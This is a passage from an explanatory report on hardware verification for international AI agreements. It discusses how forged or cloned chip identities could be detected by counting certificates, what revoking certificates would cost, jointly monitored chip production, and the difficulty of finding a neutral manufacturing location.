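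The inspector must also check that the chip presented is the one the certificate describes, because someone could present a smuggled chip running a forged identity. A foundry record of each die's wafer and its position on that wafer would help if the inspector could read the same details from the chip.

Comparing certificates with dies, as suggested for Singapore, can reveal the surplus without a visit to a data centre. Suppose the foundry ships 11,000 good dies, each meant for one chip, and the test house passes 10,000 and rejects 1,000. Requests for 10,200 certificates should then raise an alarm. The test house could hide the difference by reporting only 800 rejects, because 10,200 and 800 also add up to 11,000. To catch this, the designer needs figures the test house doesn't control, such as the number of chips buyers received. If the test house mistakenly sends back all 1,000 rejects,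 counting them will also expose the false report.

A determined government could set up a front company that claims to have received the other 200 chips. But each added lie requires more records and more people, and an inspector can ask the front company to show its chips. Under the proposal for flexible guarantees, failed devices would also go to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it harder to record a failed chip as a working one.

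*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* contains the closest published scheme for such a comparison. Chipmakers would report how many high-performance chips they produced and sold, and later holders would report where the chips went and who owned them. An international body, possibly modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would oversee the reports. The scheme does not mention certificates, but reporting their number would take little extra paperwork and make the other figures much more useful for catching forgeries.

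Counting has two weaknesses. Factories lose, break and miscount dies, so one or two forged identities could pass as ordinary error. Clones also leave the totals unchanged, so 10,000 dies would still have 10,000 certificates. A registry might still detect a clone if the same identity appeared in two places at once, but a careful smuggler would avoid this by keeping the genuine chip switched off.

### What revocation costs

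If the designer learns of the forgery but doesn't know which identities are false, it has to revoke all 10,200 certificates to be safe. That cuts off 50 genuine chips for each forged identity.

The harm to honest owners depends on whether anyone copied the keys. If the chips made their own keys and the plant only added false entries, the designer can inspect the genuine chips and issue new certificates for the same keys. Owners would lose time, and perhaps customers. If the plant had a copy of the keys, new certificates would not help, because clones could use them too. Some owners might then have to replace their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 a chip in an example, and at that price replacing the whole lot would cost $300 million.

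Makers of phones and login devices already know the risk of sharing one key among many devices. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that Android phones traditionally shared attestation keys across large batches so that a key could not be used to track one person. If one key leaks and Google revokes it, many legitimate phones also fail attestation. Swissbit, which makes small devices for secure login, shares one key among at least 100,000 units. In its *Security Advisory SB-2025-01* (2025), the company warned that an attacker with specialised equipment could recover that key and build a fake indistinguishable from the real product.

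AI chips have individual keys, so a designer that knew which identities were false could revoke only those. If it only suspected forgery, and faced angry customers and a bill of up to $300 million, it might well wait for better evidence while the forged identities stayed in use.

Short-lived certificates like Google's would make the choice less stark. The designer could let every certificate expire after a few weeks and renew only those whose owners could account for their chips. This would be awkward for data centres that keep their machines off the internet, and for owners who don't want the designer to have that much control.

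### Production that rivals could both watch

Under an international agreement on AI, a rival government would check the chips, and it might distrust the designer as much as the plant. Researchers have proposed several ways to make chips that both sides could accept.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* has the most detailed plan for joint oversight. Observers from each major bloc would work in every plant, with cameras running. One organisation would make the security processors and another would test them. Each production line would send its chips to randomly chosen test sites, so a government that controlled one site could not steer altered chips there. Random assignment does little to stop a government from creating identities for nonexistent chips, because there is no chip to steer. An observer beside the signing machine, with a separate count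 of the chips, would be more useful against this.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes monitoring chip production from memory and logic dies through packaging, testing and server assembly. According to the commentary, this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow and Nvidia designs most AI chips, although China is building its own supply chain. The commentary's alternative, if monitoring proved impossible, is a ban on producing new AI chips.

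Open designs would let both sides see what a chip is supposed to contain. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing a published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Laboratories scan a chip by stripping away its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they could speed up the work by running it in parallel and scanning only the security block. The scans could show that the chip's random-number generator matches the published design, but not whether someone had copied the chip's key.

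The same study suggests that revocable keys could reduce a distrusted designer's authority. The designer normally approves the system software a chip runs, and revoking its key might let the government checking the chip take over that role. A similar step could let each government issue its own certificate to every chip it inspects. A false certificate from the factory would then not be enough to deceive a rival, although a clone of an inspected chip might still deceive it.

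Rivals could also divide the hardware between them. In one version of the flexible guarantees plan, each bloc designs and makes its own security processor, and the device locks if the two disagree. If each processor had its own identity key, a forger would need help from both blocs, which is the arrangement with the 0.15 per cent risk in the illustration. In the plan's example, the extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the device's cost. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the two processors. The proposed solution is to nest several enclosures made by different blocs.

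Both papers describe this as far from working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, and notes that individuals with small budgets have broken leading companies' protections. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips, and replacing four million would cost about $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says most technical methods will probably need years of research. It rates physical access as more promising, because inspectors can already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras.

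Whistleblower programmes need even less technology, and an engineer on the test floor might be the only person able to expose a forced forgery. But these programmes would conflict with the secrecy laws in the table. Each host government would have to exempt people who reported to the inspectors, and an engineer in Suzhou would have to believe the exemption was real.

### No location for everyone

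It is hard to name a neutral country where the United States and China would both trust a plant. Neither would accept a plant in the other's territory. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China claims the island and the United States arms it. Singapore and Malaysia trade with both countries, but their own officials have broad powers, and some of their test houses have Chinese parent companies. Switzerland's neutrality did not protect the customers of Crypto AG.

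Petrie and colleagues hold a similar view about institutions. They consider it extremely difficult to find or create a third party that every major power would trust with inspections, and propose that a secure device on the chip fill that role. They also call for a monitored supply chain, because the device itself has to be made in some country's factory.

Rivals may do better to each make the parts that protect them and inspect the parts the other side makes than to look for a single trusted place. One option in the flexible guarantees plan is for each bloc to build the tamper-proof enclosures around the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure its rival could not open. The plan does not recommend this for the security processor, because a hidden flaw there might let one bloc shut down the other's computers.

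*The Closing Window* warns that governments' suspicion that AI chips could have been subverted may be enough to undermine mutual verification, even if nobody has subverted them. It suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware has no power. The inspectors would not need to trust any factory or certificate, but the owners would lose all the income the chips could have earned.
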